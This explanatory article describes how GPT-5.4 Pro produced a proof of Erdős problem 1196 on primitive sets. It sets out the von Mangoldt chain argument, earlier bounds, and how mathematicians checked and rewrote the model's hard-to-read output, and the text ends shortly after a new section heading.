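# How GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 1196 was checked, rewritten and accepted

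## What was the problem, and what did GPT-5.4 Pro produce?

Erdős Problem #1196 is a question in number theory about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in 1966 and guessed the answer. Nobody could prove their guess until 13 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model that OpenAI sells through ChatGPT, returned a correct proof to Liam Price, an amateur who had typed in the problem. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which Price wrote with seven others, gives a cleaned-up proof and several further theorems based on the same idea.

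Problem 1196 takes its number from erdosproblems.com, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023. Erdős, who died in 1996, left problems in more than a thousand papers. Each problem has a page with its status and references and, since August 2025, a comment thread where professionals and hobbyists discuss it. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

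### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

Mathematicians call a set of whole numbers greater than 1 *primitive* if no member divides another member. For example, {4, 5, 6} is primitive, but {4, 5, 8} is not, because 4 divides 8. The primes are the standard example of a primitive set. More generally, for any k ≥ 1, the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set. For k = 2 these are 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and so on, and multiplying any of them by a whole number greater than 1 gives a number with at least three prime factors, which is not in the set. The integers greater than x and at most 2x also form a primitive set, because the smallest proper multiple of any member is its double, which is greater than 2x.

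The idea of a primitive set goes back to work in the 1930s on abundant numbers, which are smaller than the sum of their proper divisors. Harold Davenport showed with heavy analytic methods that abundant numbers make up a definite positive share of all numbers. Erdős then found an elementary proof using primitive sets of abundant numbers, and people began to study primitive sets for their own sake.

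To measure how large a primitive set is, Erdős attached a score to it, now called the Erdős sum:

$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For {4, 5, 6} the three terms are about 0.180, 0.124 and 0.093, so the sum is about 0.40. Small members dominate. The number 2 on its own contributes 0.72.

The weight 1/(a log a) is small enough to keep the sum over any primitive set finite, even though the sum over all whole numbers up to x still grows without limit (very slowly, like log log x). Plain reciprocals would be too large, since the reciprocals of the primes already add up to infinity. Erdős proved in 1935 that one upper bound holds for every primitive set. *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (Lichtman and Pomerance, 2019) recounts this history. Erdős later asked whether the primes have the largest sum of all, which is about 1.6366. Jared Duker Lichtman,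 a number theorist now at Stanford, proved in his 2022 doctoral thesis that they do.

The integers between x and 2x, by contrast, have an Erdős sum close to log log 2x − log log x, which is roughly log 2 divided by log x. This is about 0.10 when x is a thousand and 0.05 when x is a million, and it tends to 0 as x grows. So a primitive set can contain every integer in a long interval and still have a very small Erdős sum.

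### The conjecture

Most of the primes' score comes from a few small ones, with 2, 3 and 5 alone contributing 1.149 of the 1.6366. The infinitely many primes above a million add only about 0.07. The primes are therefore a poor choice when small numbers are excluded, and the natural question is what the best choice would score.

Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that it scores 1, in the limit. In symbols, if A is a primitive set and every member of A is at least x, then

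$$f(A)\le 1+o(1)\quad\text{as }x\to\infty.$$

The symbol o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as x grows, at no specified rate. The conjecture therefore allows a set of numbers above x to score a little more than 1, by at most this error. The same error term must work for every primitive set above x. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, a version of the question in the language Lean, shows this most clearly because it introduces a single error function before the sets.

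Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof as code, and the computer accepts the code only if every step follows logically. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people can so far express only a limited range of mathematics in Lean, and that the proof for Problem 1196 was a rare one that software could translate into Lean automatically.

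A sharper form of the conjecture replaces o(1) with O(1/log x), which means the error is at most a fixed constant times 1/log x. Unlike o(1), this sets a minimum rate at which the error must shrink. That rate is slow, since 1/log x is about 0.072 when x is a million and still about 0.004 when x is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

Could the true limit be lower than 1? It could not, and the numbers with exactly k prime factors show why. The smallest of them is 2 multiplied by itself k times, so by choosing k large enough one can push the whole set above any given x. Their Erdős sum, meanwhile, does not fade away. Write $\mathbb{N}_k$ for the set. Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Mo Dick Wong proved in 2024 that

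$$f(\mathbb{N}_k)=1-(c+o(1))\,k^2\,2^{-k},\qquad c\approx 0.0656,$$

with the o(1) now shrinking as k grows. The main term of the shortfall is about 0.006 for k = 10 and 0.00003 for k = 20. However large x is, some primitive set above x has a sum as close to 1 as one likes.

A rough calculation explains where the 1 comes from. The weight has a convenient form as an integral,

$$\frac{1}{n\log n}=\int_1^\infty \frac{ds}{n^s},$$

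so the Erdős sum of $\mathbb{N}_k$ is the integral over s > 1 of the sum of $n^{-s}$ over all n with k prime factors. Let P(s) be the sum of $p^{-s}$ over the primes. If one multiplies out the k-th power of P(s), each product of k different primes turns up k! times, so the sum over $\mathbb{N}_k$ is roughly $P(s)^k/k!$. Near s = 1, where nearly all the contribution lies when k is large, P(s) is close to log(1/(s − 1)). Call that logarithm u, change variables, and the integral becomes

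$$\int_0^\infty \frac{u^k e^{-u}}{k!}\,du = 1.$$

This leaves out both the products with repeated primes and a constant in the approximation to P(s). For large k, the two errors cancel.

One well-chosen family of sets is enough to settle this half of the question. The other half, that no primitive set of large numbers can do better, has to be proved for every such set, and it stayed open for sixty years.

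### The bounds before 2026

The first upper bound is implicit in Erdős's 1935 paper. The University of Seville's *Erdös primitive set conjecture* gives the central step of the argument. For each member a of a primitive set, let P(a) now denote the largest prime factor of a, and let $L_a$ be the set of all multiples am where m has no prime factor smaller than P(a).

Two such collections never overlap. If a number belonged to both $L_a$ and $L_b$, then a and b would each be the product of the first few of its prime factors, listed from smallest to largest. The smaller of a and b would then divide the larger, which cannot happen in a primitive set.

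Now count. The share of all whole numbers that lie in $L_a$ is

$$\frac1a\prod_{p<P(a)}\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr),$$

and since the collections do not overlap, the shares add up to at most 1. For {4, 5, 6} they are 1/4, 1/15 and 1/12, for a total of 2/5. A classical theorem of Franz Mertens says that the product over primes is close to $e^{-\gamma}/\log P(a)$, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. It follows that for sets of large numbers the sum of 1/(a log P(a)) is at most about $e^\gamma$, or 1.781. Because P(a) is never larger than a, the Erdős sum is no larger either. Terence Tao, one of the eight authors, derives the same figure in a different language on his blog, in What's new's *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

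The last step is wasteful. If the largest prime factor of a is around the square root of a, then log P(a) is only half of log a, and replacing one by the other loses a factor of two. The argument also uses very little information about a. Lichtman made this precise by defining a weaker kind of primitive set, the L-primitive sets (L for lexicographic), which capture only the information in the largest prime factor. Erdős's 1935 proof works for them too, but Alexeev and colleagues point out that the conjectured limit of 1 fails for them by a factor of $e^\gamma$. Getting below 1.781 therefore required using more about a number than its largest prime factor.

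Lichtman did so by bringing in the second-largest. He associated a whole family of L-primitive sets with the primitive set he started from, and in this way kept track of the two largest prime factors together. The paper that came out of this (2023) contains his proof that the primes have the largest sum of all, and for sets of large numbers it gives the bound

$$f(A)\le e^\gamma\,\frac{\pi}{4}+o(1)\approx 1.399.$$

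That was the record when GPT-5.4 Pro took up the problem. heise online's *Creative solution* puts the remaining gap at about 40 percent.

An obvious way to continue was to track the three largest prime factors, then four, then k, and hope that the bound falls to 1 as k grows. Lichtman had planned this for a long time, but he explained in the thread attached to Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* that each further prime adds a variable. When he translated the problem from whole numbers into continuous quantities, he had to optimise an integral in k dimensions. This is trivial in one dimension, the case in his paper, but in general it "seems quite complicated". He had occasionally asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about these integrals, with mixed results for small k. So AI had already been used on the problem before April 2026, but on Lichtman's route.

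### One prompt on 13 April

Price and his friend Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, had been putting Erdős problems to ChatGPT since December 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that they announced a solution to Problem 333 early on Christmas morning, and that a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper. In January they obtained a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. By then Price routinely asked the chatbot for a solution, gave the answer to a fresh instance to check, and repeated the process until he had something that looked workable.

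Price gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon, without knowing the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The BBC radio programme More or Less, in *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), and BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* both give the date as 13 April. The model returned a proof after about 80 minutes. It took about 30 more to turn the proof into a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. On the forum, Price called the result a "one-shot (supposed) solution" and contrasted it with Problem 851, which had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

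Accounts of the prompt differ slightly. Physics World reported that Price gave the model only the problem statement, but Price told More or Less that he "came up with a clever prompt". His trick may have been more psychological than mathematical. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that he and Price had learned to mislead the model into thinking a problem was easier than it was, because it made little headway on problems it took to be open. None of these accounts describes Price supplying a mathematical idea, and he did not have the training to supply one. Alexeev and colleagues call the run "autonomous" and link to the shared conversation.

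What came back proved more than the question asked. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had wanted 1 + o(1). GPT-5.4 Pro delivered the sharper form,

$$f(A)\le 1+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log x}\right),$$

for every primitive set whose members are all at least x. The proof did not go through Lichtman's integrals at all. It used a random walk from a number down through its divisors, with probabilities taken from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. The text was correct, though hard to read.

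Price could not tell whether the solution was correct. He gave it to a second instance of the model, which reported no errors. This was weak evidence, since language models still miss many mistakes in proofs. He then sent the solution to Barreto, who thought it might be special and emailed it to Lichtman. Price also posted it on the problem's thread at erdosproblems.com, where anyone could check it.

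### From the run to the edit of 12 May

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Price gives the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and gets a proof after about 80 minutes | More or Less, BBC Mundo |
| 17 April | A forum member uses another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to go back through the 55-page reasoning record of the run and look for the origin of the idea | Bloom (forum thread) |
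| Late April | The website lists the problem as solved, with a proof verified in Lean | heise online |
| By 28 April | The story has reached the general press; on this day the magazine corrects its description of the Erdős sum | Scientific American |
| 4 May | Tao announces the paper by the eight authors and calls it a work in progress | What's new |
| 12 May | Bloom's site records an edit to the problem page, which now carries the label "PROVED (LEAN)", credits GPT-5.4 Pro "(prompted by Price)" and cites the paper | Bloom |

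## How does the proof work?

A *divisibility chain* is a sequence of numbers in which each one divides the one before it, such as 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain, because the smaller of any two numbers in the chain divides the larger. The proof of Problem 1196 applies this fact to a chain chosen at random.

Suppose the chain starts at some number and keeps moving to a smaller divisor by a random rule until it reaches 1. It meets a given primitive set A once or not at all, so on average it meets A at most once. That average is also the sum, over the members a of A, of the probability that the chain passes through a. Hence

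$$\sum_{a\in A}\Pr(\text{the chain passes through }a)\le 1.$$

This holds for every primitive set and every random rule. If some rule made the chain pass through each large n with probability close to 1/(n log n), the left-hand side would be close to the Erdős sum, and the conjecture would follow.

Combinatorialists have long used this argument on finite collections. For example, a chain on the divisors of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 can start at 210 and at each step divide by one of the remaining primes, chosen with equal probability. By symmetry, the chain passes through each of the six products of two primes with probability 1/6, and through each single prime and each product of three primes with probability 1/4. It therefore passes through every divisor of 210 with probability at least 1/6, so a primitive set of these divisors has at most six members.

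An argument of this kind is strong enough for this problem, at least in principle, though that isn't guaranteed in advance for a given problem. Alexeev and colleagues point out that a theorem of Richard Stanley, combined with the duality theory of linear programming, gives a converse. If the weights of the members of every primitive set add up to at most M, then some random chain passes through each n with probability at least the weight of n divided by M. So if the conjecture was true, a suitable random chain had to exist. The converse does not specify the chain or guarantee that anyone could calculate with it.

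### The von Mangoldt chain

The chain that works takes its probabilities from the von Mangoldt function Λ. If q is a power of a prime p (including p itself), then Λ(q) = log p, and otherwise Λ(q) = 0. So Λ(8) = log 2, Λ(9) = log 3 and Λ(6) = 0. The values over all the divisors of a number n add up to log n:

$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n.$$

For n = 12, the prime-power divisors are 2, 3 and 4, and they contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. In general, a prime p that appears k times in the factorization of n contributes log p once for each of p, p², …, pᵏ. Adding these logarithms over all the primes gives log n, because n is the product of its prime factors.

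Dividing the identity by log n gives probabilities that add up to 1. The *von Mangoldt chain* moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n and stops when it reaches 1. It is a Markov chain, meaning that the next move depends only on the present number.

From 12 it moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.442. Following each branch down to 1 gives five routes:

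| Route from 12 | Probability | Product of two primes on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 | 6 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 | 6 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 |
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 | none |

The only products of two primes that divide 12 are 4 and 6, and the chain passes through one of them with probability 0.721. With probability 0.279 it divides by 4, which removes two prime factors at once, so it goes from three prime factors to one and skips the primitive set of products of two primes. The upper bound still holds, because it only needs the chain to meet A *at most* once, but some of the probability goes unused.

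A rough calculation makes it plausible that this chain passes through n with a probability near 1/(n log n). For a typical large n, the ratio log q/log n is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, according to a comment in Bloom's forum thread. Each step therefore multiplies the logarithm of the current number n by a random fraction, which lowers log log n by 1 on average. So the chain visits about one number in each range over which log log n grows by 1. The weights 1/(n log n) in such a range also add up to about 1, since the integral of 1/(t log t) is log log t. The total is right, but the proof also needs it to be spread correctly over the individual numbers.

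### From the chain to the bound

A chain that starts at one number can only reach that number's divisors, so Alexeev and colleagues let chains start everywhere in a long range to cover all large numbers at once. They first assume that A lies between x and some finite X. The result still holds for infinite sets, because the Erdős sum of an infinite set is the limit of the sums over its members up to X as X grows, and their bound does not depend on X.

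Now release an amount b(n) ≥ 0 of "mass" at each n from x to X, and let it move down through the divisors, splitting at every step in the proportions Λ(q)/log n. Let h(n) be the total mass that passes through n, including whatever starts there. Each unit of mass meets the primitive set at most once on average, so

$$\sum_{a\in A}h(a)\le\sum_n b(n).$$

The total starting mass need not be 1. Whatever it comes to is the upper bound.

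Write ν₀(n) for the target 1/(n log n). The aim is to choose b so that h(n) is exactly ν₀(n) for every n in the range. If every multiple nq of n already carries its target mass, the amount that n receives from above is

$$\sum_{2\le q\le X/n}\nu_0(nq)\,\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}=\frac1n\sum_{2\le q\le X/n}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log^2(nq)}.$$

So let b(n) be the shortfall, ν₀(n) minus this amount. Numbers above X/2 have no larger multiple in the range, so they receive nothing and start with their full target. One can then work downwards a number at a time. At each n, all its larger multiples up to X already carry the right mass, and b(n) makes up the difference. Hence h(n) = 1/(n log n) exactly, for every n from x to X.

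In a small example, x = 4 and X = 12. The numbers from 7 to 12 start with their full targets, such as 0.034 at 12. The target at 6 is 0.093. It receives only 0.279 × 0.034 ≈ 0.009, from 12, so b(6) is 0.084. The target at 4 is 0.180. It receives 0.020 from 8 and 0.015 from 12, so b(4) is 0.145. The starting masses add up to 0.639, so no primitive set of numbers from 4 to 12 can have an Erdős sum above 0.639. The largest sum is 0.560, for the set {4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11}.

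#### The starting mass is never negative

The argument would collapse if some b(n) came out negative, since "at most once per unit of mass" makes no sense for negative mass. What has to hold is

$$\sum_{q}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log^2(nq)}\le\frac1{\log n}\qquad(n\ge 2).$$

This looks awkward because of the squared logarithm in the denominator. An integral removes it:

$$\frac1{\log^2 a}=\int_0^\infty u\,a^{-u}\,du .$$

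Put a = nq and exchange the sum with the integral. The left-hand side becomes

$$\int_0^\infty u\,n^{-u}\Bigl(\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q^{1+u}}\Bigr)du .$$

The sum in brackets is at most 1/u. If we accept this for now, the factors u and 1/u cancel, leaving the integral of $n^{-u}$, which is 1/log n, exactly the amount allowed.

The bound 1/u comes from the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) = 1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + …, for which

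$$\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q^s}=-\frac{\zeta'(s)}{\zeta(s)}\qquad(s>1).$$

If one changes the sign of every second term of ζ(s), one gets the Dirichlet eta function, η(s) = 1 − 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s). Mathematicians have known for some time that η increases with s. Taking logarithms of that product and differentiating gives

$$\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q^{1+u}}\le\frac{\log 2}{2^u-1}\le\frac1u .$$

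The middle expression is slightly smaller than 1/u, which leaves some slack in the inequality for b(n). Problem 1196 does not need this slack, but some of the other theorems in the paper do.

#### Counting the mass that crosses x

It remains to add up the starting masses. Adding the formulas for b(n) directly is possible but unilluminating, and there is a shortcut. All the mass starts at x or above and all of it ends at 1, so every unit steps across x exactly once. The total starting mass therefore equals the mass that steps from some r ≥ x to some number below x. The mass passing through r is 1/(r log r), and a fraction Λ(q)/log r of it goes to r/q. So

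$$f(A)\le\sum_{x\le r\le X}\frac1{r\log^2 r}\sum_{\substack{q\mid r\\ r/q<x}}\Lambda(q).$$

In the small case above, this sum runs over the steps that land on 1, 2 or 3. It again comes to 0.639.

Next, sort the steps by where they land. Write n = r/q for the landing point, so that r = nq, and drop the upper limit X, which can only make the sum larger:

$$f(A)\le\sum_{n<x}\frac1n\sum_{q\ge x/n}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log^2(nq)} .$$

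The inner sum looks like the one in the non-negativity condition, except that q now starts at x/n. Here one needs a theorem that Mertens proved in the nineteenth century:

$$\sum_{q\le y}\frac{\Lambda(q)}q=\log y+O(1),$$

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed constant however large y is. Since log y is the integral of 1/t from 1 to y, one may replace the sum over q by an integral over t at the cost of a small error:

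$$\int_{x/n}^\infty\frac{dt}{t\log^2(nt)}=\frac1{\log x}.$$

Substituting v = log(nt) turns the integral into the integral of 1/v² from log x to infinity, which does not depend on the landing point n. The error in the replacement is at most a constant times 1/log² x, because the factor 1/log²(nq) is at most 1/log² x when nq is at least x.

So about 1/(n log x) of the mass lands on each n below x. The reciprocals 1/n for n below x add up to log x + O(1), and therefore

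$$f(A)\le\bigl(\log x+O(1)\bigr)\Bigl(\frac1{\log x}+O\Bigl(\frac1{\log^2x}\Bigr)\Bigr)=1+O\Bigl(\frac1{\log x}\Bigr).$$

This is the theorem. The proof uses the assumption that A is primitive only once, to show that a chain meets A at most once. Everything after that is a calculation about whole numbers in general, and it gives one error term that works for every primitive set above x, as the conjecture requires.

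Alexeev and colleagues report that Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, has since analysed a variant of the argument and got a more precise estimate of the error. It gives 1 + γ/log x plus a term of order 1/log² x, where γ is again Euler's constant. The true error may be far smaller. The best examples known, the products of k primes, fall short of 1 by an amount that shrinks exponentially in k. Alexeev and colleagues doubt that the von Mangoldt chain is the right tool for closing this gap, because it skips exactly these sets.

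### A weight that the chain preserves

The proof above has to add new mass to the chain at every number from x to X because slightly too little arrives from above to keep the mass at 1/(n log n). The paper calls 1/(n log n) a *sub-invariant* weight for the von Mangoldt chain, meaning that what the chain carries into n does not exceed the weight of n. The blog post in which Alexeev and colleagues announced the paper reverses this inequality. The paper's version is correct, and it makes b(n) non-negative.

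An *invariant* weight would be one for which the two amounts agree exactly, so that

$$\nu(n)=\sum_{q>1}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\,\nu(nq).$$

Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found an explicit one in the forum discussion. It gives the number 1 the weight 1, and every larger n the weight

$$\nu_\Lambda(n)=\log n\int_1^\infty\frac{n^{-s}}{\zeta(s)}\,ds.$$

To check it, put the formula into the right-hand side of the previous equation. The factor log(nq) cancels, and the sum over q turns into −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) by the identity given earlier. The result is

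$$\int_1^\infty\frac{-\zeta'(s)}{\zeta(s)^2}\,n^{-s}\,ds .$$

The fraction is the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Integrating by parts moves the derivative onto $n^{-s}$, which produces the factor log n and gives ν_Λ(n). The boundary terms vanish because 1/ζ(s) is 0 at s = 1 and $n^{-s}$ tends to 0 for large s. For n = 1, the integral is the total increase of 1/ζ(s) from 0 to 1, so it equals ν_Λ(1) = 1.

How close is this weight to 1/(n log n)? For large n almost all of the integral comes from s near 1, where 1/ζ(s) is approximately (s − 1) − γ(s − 1)². Integrating these two terms gives

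$$\nu_\Lambda(n)=\Bigl(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\log n}+O\Bigl(\frac1{\log^2n}\Bigr)\Bigr)\frac1{n\log n}.$$

An invariant weight lets one run the chain backwards. Define an upward chain that moves from n to nq with probability

$$\frac{\nu_\Lambda(nq)}{\nu_\Lambda(n)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)} .$$

For a fixed n these numbers add up to 1, which is what invariance means. Suppose this chain starts at 1 and climbs forever. It then passes through n with probability ν_Λ(n), which we can prove by working upwards from 1. To reach n, the chain must come from n/q for some divisor q. If it passes through n/q with probability ν_Λ(n/q), then the step from n/q to n contributes ν_Λ(n)Λ(q)/log n. These contributions add up to ν_Λ(n) over all q, because the values Λ(q) add up to log n.

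A primitive set meets this upward chain at most once too, so

$$\sum_{a\in A}\nu_\Lambda(a)\le1$$

for every primitive set A. There is no error term and no assumption about the size of the members. The error appears only when one goes back from ν_Λ to 1/(n log n). If all members are at least x, this gives

$$f(A)\le1+\frac{2\gamma}{\log x}+O\Bigl(\frac1{\log^2x}\Bigr).$$

This second proof of the theorem is shorter than the first and needs no choice of starting masses. The constant 2γ is twice Sothanaphan's.

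### Why the Mertens chain loses a factor of e^γ

The same recipe applies to other chains. The *Mertens chain* always divides by the largest prime factor P(n), so from 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1, with no randomness at all. It also has an invariant weight:

$$\nu_{\text{Mertens}}(n)=\frac{e^\gamma}n\prod_{p<P(n)}\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr).$$

The chain reaches n only from numbers np with p ≥ P(n). When the weights of those numbers are added, neighbouring terms cancel, leaving the weight of n.

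Going downwards the chain is predictable, but its reversal is random. Starting from 1, it multiplies by one prime after another, never by a smaller prime than the last. It passes through n with probability

$$\frac1n\prod_{p<P(n)}\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr).$$

This is the share of whole numbers that belong to the collection L_n in Erdős's 1935 argument. The inequality "the probabilities add up to at most 1" restates his observation that these collections do not overlap. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* therefore treats the Mertens chain as implicit in most earlier work on the subject.

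By Mertens' theorem on products, the probability is close to $e^{-\gamma}/(n\log P(n))$. Compare this with the target 1/(n log n). The ratio of the two is

$$e^{-\gamma}\,\frac{\log n}{\log P(n)} .$$

For a prime near a million, log n and log P(n) are equal and the ratio is about 0.56. For 2²⁰, also near a million, the product over smaller primes is empty, so the chain passes through the number with probability 1/n, nearly 14 times the target. Averaged over all n up to a large bound, log n/log P(n) is close to e^γ, so the ratio averages about 1. The Mertens chain therefore makes the right number of visits overall, but it visits numbers whose prime factors are all small too often and numbers with a large prime factor too rarely. An upper bound has to hold for every primitive set, including one made up of numbers with a large prime factor. For such a set, the chain's visit probabilities are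 only about 0.56 of the target, and the reciprocal of that ratio is the old constant, 1.781.

The bias arises because the chain removes the largest prime at each step, so every remaining prime factor is at most as large as the one removed. Repeating this increasingly favors numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small.

An analysis of the Mertens chain cannot avoid the loss if it uses only the fact that the chain meets the set at most once. Sets with this property are called L-primitive. Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, built L-primitive sets of arbitrarily large numbers whose Erdős sums come as close to e^γ as one likes. Every member a of these sets has a largest prime factor close to a on the logarithmic scale, and almost every whole number has a chain that meets the set. Erdős's two inequalities are then both nearly equalities, so tightening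 them cannot remove the loss.

A truly primitive set cannot be as bad as this, and Lichtman worked out how much better it must be. Suppose every member satisfies a < P(a)^{1+v} for some v between 0 and 1. The smaller v is, the closer the members are to being prime and the greater the danger. But Lichtman showed that the collections L_a then cover at most a share of about √v of all whole numbers. His reason is that one can multiply each a by many further numbers c, built from medium-sized primes, and the collections L_{ac} still do not overlap, so that they have to share the available space. Meanwhile, a number with a = P(a)^{1+v} wins back a factor of 1/(1 + v), since log a is 1 + v times log P(a). The worst possible mixture of different values of v gives

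$$\int_0^1\frac1{1+v}\cdot\frac{dv}{2\sqrt v}=\frac\pi4 ,$$

and this is where the record of e^γπ/4 ≈ 1.399 came from. It repairs part of the loss but keeps the chain that causes it.

The von Mangoldt chain does not have the bias to begin with. Its upward version passes through every n near a million with about 0.92 of the target probability, whether n is a prime or 2²⁰, and the figure tends to 1 as n grows. The equation for an invariant weight shows why this is possible:

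$$\nu(n)=\sum_{q>1}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\,\nu(nq).$$

The formula depends on the factorisation of q, through Λ(q), but not on that of n. If the weights on the right depend only on the size of nq, the weight on the left depends only on the size of n. Using a smooth weight such as 1/(n log n) on the right can therefore give almost the same weight on the left. A member of Bloom's forum called this the key feature of the chain.

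| | Mertens chain | Von Mangoldt chain |
|---|---|---|
| Step from n | to n/P(n), always | to n/q, with probability Λ(q)/log n |
| Invariant weight, for large P(n) or n | about 1/(n log P(n)) | about 1/(n log n) |
| Largest possible total weight of a primitive set | e^γ ≈ 1.781 | 1 |
| Can it jump over the products of k primes? | no | yes |

Forum members tried to get rid of the jumps by removing only one prime at a time, going from n to n/p with probability v_p(n) log p/log n, where v_p(n) is the number of times p divides n. They found an explicit invariant weight under which the products of k primes have a total weight of exactly 1, so the jumps are gone. But for large n this weight is proportional to 1/(n log n) divided by the factorials v_p(n)! of all the exponents. A large number divisible by 4 but not by 8, with no other repeated prime, therefore gets only about half the weight of a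 number of similar size without repeated primes. If it is divisible by 8 but not by 16, it gets about a sixth. The proof as it stands does not work with this weight. After further discussion, forum members expected this chain to also have an invariant weight without the factorials, but probably one with a much messier formula.

### The proof as a flow network

One can also write the proof without probability, by tracking what flows into and out of a set of numbers. Draw an arrow from nq to n for all n ≥ 1 and q > 1, and let it carry an amount Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). This is the mass that the von Mangoldt chain would send along the arrow if nq held its target. The outflow of each n > 1 is exactly 1/(n log n), because the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n. Its inflow is the same up to an error of order 1/(n log² n), by Mertens' theorem on sums. Let A be a finite primitive set of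 numbers that are at least x, and let Ω consist of all divisors of members of A that are at least x. No arrow into a member a of A starts inside Ω, because if aq were in Ω, it would divide some member b of A, and then a would divide b, which is impossible in a primitive set. All the inflow to members of A therefore comes from outside Ω, so the flow into Ω is at least f(A) minus an error of order 1/log x. Every arrow that leaves Ω ends below x, because Ω contains all divisors of its members that are at least x. The flow across x is at most 1 + O(1/log x), by the calculation in the first proof. The inflow and outflow of Ω differ by at most the sum of the errors at its members, which is also of order 1/log x, and so f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

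## What was wrong with the raw output, and how was it rewritten?

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof was correct, but even specialists found it hard to follow. Lichtman, who held the previous record on the problem, told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. heise online judged it "by no means ready for publication". Over the next three weeks, mathematicians and other forum members analyzed the argument and reworked it in several ways.

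### What the model wrote

Price asked for a proof but didn't ask the model to explain it. A reader quoted his prompt in pr337h4m's discussion thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price told the model not to search the internet, presented the problem as a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and demanded a full proof or disproof. He ended by repeating that the argument might need creative elements, but gave no mathematical hint.

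The raw output already contained the central idea, the use of the von Mangoldt process. Tao wrote in Bloom's forum thread that this process was a prominent feature of the original run. In the blog post announcing their paper, Alexeev and colleagues credit the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to it, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The wider framework, which links a downward chain, a weight and an upward chain, came from the forum discussion.

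A forum member later had GPT-5.4 Thinking question the original model about how it reached the proof. The summary lists the checks that the idea that worked had passed: the probabilities add up to 1, a chain meets the set at most once, the amounts obey a recurrence, and the starting mass stays manageable. These match the steps of the first proof in the previous section. But a model's later account of its own work is weak evidence of how the text was organised.

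Tao criticized AI-generated proofs, including this one, for tending to "dwell at length on rather routine components of an argument" without stressing the original and important parts. In this proof, the routine parts are the estimates of sums over primes, which any analytic number theorist could supply. The original part is the one-line idea of dividing n by q with probability Λ(q)/log n. If a proof gives that idea no more emphasis than the estimates, a reader can check that it works without seeing why anyone would try it.

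### Hard to read, but not wrong

Nobody who worked on the text has named a step that needed repair. Tao wrote that the model had managed the technical steps needed "to convert the viable idea into an actual proof". The paper by Alexeev and colleagues attributes the initial proof of the theorem to the autonomous run, and adds that the human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI-generated ones as starting points where appropriate. These statements are not a line-by-line report on the raw text, but a gap that experts had to fill would have been an obvious thing to mention, and both Lichtman and Tao spoke freely about the text's other faults.

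The blog post is far easier to follow than the raw output, but it has at least two mistakes besides the reversed inequality mentioned earlier. It leaves out a factor of 1/n, which the paper includes, in the probability that the upward Mertens chain passes through n. It also states a theorem about odd numbers for sets whose members have *at most* k prime factors, while the paper correctly says *at least* k. The post's version is false because, for k = 2, it would imply that the Erdős sum of the odd primes is no larger than that of the products of two odd primes.

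After the paper appeared, a forum member asked ChatGPT to draw a poster of the result. Another member, with help from GPT-5.5 Thinking, found several errors in it, including a wrong step in the downward chain and a wrong formula for the upward one. The corrected poster still drew an objection because it gave 1 + o(1) as the upper bound on the probability that the chain meets A, but a probability can never exceed 1. The error term appears only when one converts that probability into the Erdős sum.

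### Where the von Mangoldt function comes from

The biggest gap in the raw output was the missing motivation for its choice of probabilities. One forum member tried to reconstruct that motivation with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the resulting explanation makes the choice look much less arbitrary.

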